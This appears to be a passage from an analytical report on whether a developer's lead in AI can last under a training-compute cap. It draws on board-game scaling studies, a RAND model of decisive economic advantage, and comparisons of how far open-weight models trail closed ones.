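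Mertens and colleagues' results can't show how long a secret lasts. Their equation gives each company one fixed advantage for the whole period, and they had too few models per company to test whether that advantage changed. An advantage that faded after a year could produce a similar estimate to one that lasted throughout.

Private data also seems more likely to give a company a lead in particular fields than a general one. Pilz and colleagues list small models that did better than GPT-4 in finance, coding assistance or role-playing but were far behind it overall. An industry near the limit might therefore have several leaders, each ahead where its data is best. The exception would be a company with private records of many kinds of work, which Reed thinks AI most lacks, because it could have a higher ceiling across much of the economy.

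Even then, a rival could steal the trained model. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors and governments to try. A thief who gets a model's parameters benefits from the secret methods and data used to train it without learning what they were.

### Contests that a small edge decides

A small advantage can be worth a lot when the reward depends on beating someone. Pilz and colleagues cite automated trading, where a slightly faster trader can exploit tiny price differences, and law, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument. In such fields, two models with nearly equal losses might bring very different rewards.

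*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures how an advantage in compute turns into wins. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Between random and perfect play, ten times the training compute added about 500 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Jones points out that the odds would be the same if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of compute and the highest number won.

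Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the exercise with Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five tokens. They found that the expected score of player i against player j, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / [1 + (C_j/C_i)^α]

where C_i and C_j are the players' training compute. The exponent α was 0.55 for both games, and Neumann and Gros calculated about 1.3 from Jones's Hex results. They don't know why the games differ. The table applies the formula to several sizes of lead.

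| Leader's compute relative to the follower's | Expected score, Connect Four and Pentago | Expected score, Hex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1× | 51% | 53% |
| 1.8× | 58% | 68% |
| 3× | 65% | 81% |
| 10× | 78% | 95% |

This formula depends only on the ratio. If an efficiency gain is worth as much as the same gain in compute, a developer with a tenfold efficiency lead wins just as often after both sides become 10,000 times as efficient, even though the gap in loss falls by three quarters. A lead under a cap could therefore matter for longest in competition, and loss curves would not show this.

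The advantage disappears once both players are perfect. In both studies, strength stopped rising at that point, and the largest Connect Four models came within 10 Elo points of a program that plays perfectly, a difference of about one extra win in 70 games. The compute needed for perfect play depends on the game. Jones found that it grows sevenfold each time the board gains one row and column. Adding ten rows and columns would take about 280 million times as much compute, if the trend held that far.

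Trading and hacking are probably more like a game on a very large board than like Connect Four, because opponents keep inventing new moves. An efficiency ceiling would still end the leader's advantage, since two developers with the same effective compute would each win half the time even if neither played perfectly. Before they reached the ceiling, a developer whose lead had shrunk from 10× to 1.8× would win 58% to 68% of games.

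The follower can also compete by using more compute when it runs its model. In Jones's experiments, a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in the compute used to search for moves during play. At that rate, a follower with a tenfold disadvantage in training compute could make up for it by searching about fifteen times as much. A training cap doesn't forbid this, so the developer with the most chips for running models would win some contests, and that may well be the richer developer.

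### An early lead that becomes an economic one

A leader might lose its technical advantage but stay ahead in wealth. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies that both use advanced AI. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself so strongly that the follower can no longer restore the balance in any useful amount of time.

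The gap in income per person is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Each Δ is the leader's value minus the follower's, on a logarithmic scale. κ is capital per person, x is the quality of the technology, z measures how widely the economy uses AI, and α is capital's share of income. Suppose both economies have equally good technology (Δx = 0) and equal capital per person (Δκ = 0). If wider use of AI gives the leader twice the follower's effective labour per person, and α is one third, the leader's income is still 59% higher.

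Three feedback loops can widen the gap. Better AI can speed up AI research, wider use can produce data that improves the AI, and higher income can buy hardware that allows still wider use. In a summary also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports 4,000 simulations with different assumptions. In 40% to 60% of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. The median time to reach that ratio was about 10 years when AI improved itself and 14.5 years when it did not.

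An efficiency ceiling would remove much of this effect. Of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% involved AI speeding up its own progress. The model holds the strength of that feedback constant, so a technical lead can grow without end, which is impossible if both sides are approaching the same ceiling. Only 82 of the 4,000 simulations (about 2%) reached a hundredfold gap without that feedback, nearly all by reinvesting income in hardware, although some of the others might also have reached it that way.

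These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. The model also assumes that AI can do any human job, which a cap of 10^24 FLOP is supposed to prevent, and it describes whole economies instead of companies. Past leads of this kind have eroded, including two that Sytsma mentions, Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors.

A more modest version of the argument has better support. Customers get used to a product, and Pilz and colleagues note that Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which can make switching hard. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, companies with closed models took 96% of the model revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, between May and September 2025. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models there were open ones,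 which anyone can download. The two figures are almost a year apart, and because open models are much cheaper, revenue understates how much people use them. Still, companies evidently don't need to be far ahead to earn most of the money.

Under a cap, that money can't buy a larger training run, but it can pay for researchers, expert-written data and chips to run more copies of a model. An economic lead could therefore slow rivals' progress in catching up on efficiency, and it could last after they have caught up.

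### What the lag of open models measures

Estimates of how far followers are behind usually rely on open models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December 2026, with the first closed model to reach the same score, which had done so 93 days earlier. In its May analysis, Epoch AI estimated the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from an earlier estimate of three. The lag varies by subject. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October.

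The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, though unreliable hosting of open models might account for part of that difference. Raschka notes that closed developers may also have better unreleased models.

Even an exact time lag wouldn't measure the gap in capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model hadn't changed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open model that scored 51 on a general index in June. A closed model had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model scored 60.

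These comparisons also do not control for compute. The next table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and its general capability index. The compute estimates for the two closed models are speculative, and each score could be off by several points.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
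| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. At equal compute, it might have matched or even beaten GPT-5. But its developer could also use those extra months of published research, and possibly train on the output of closed models, so the comparison doesn't prove that the developer was more efficient. Closed companies have little reason to publish their best result at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so it remains unknown.

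If a cap slowed research, followers could also fall further behind in time while the difference between their models and the leader's stayed the same. A threefold efficiency lead is a one-year lag if efficiency triples every year, but a lag of nearly two and a half years if efficiency grows by 1.57× a year.
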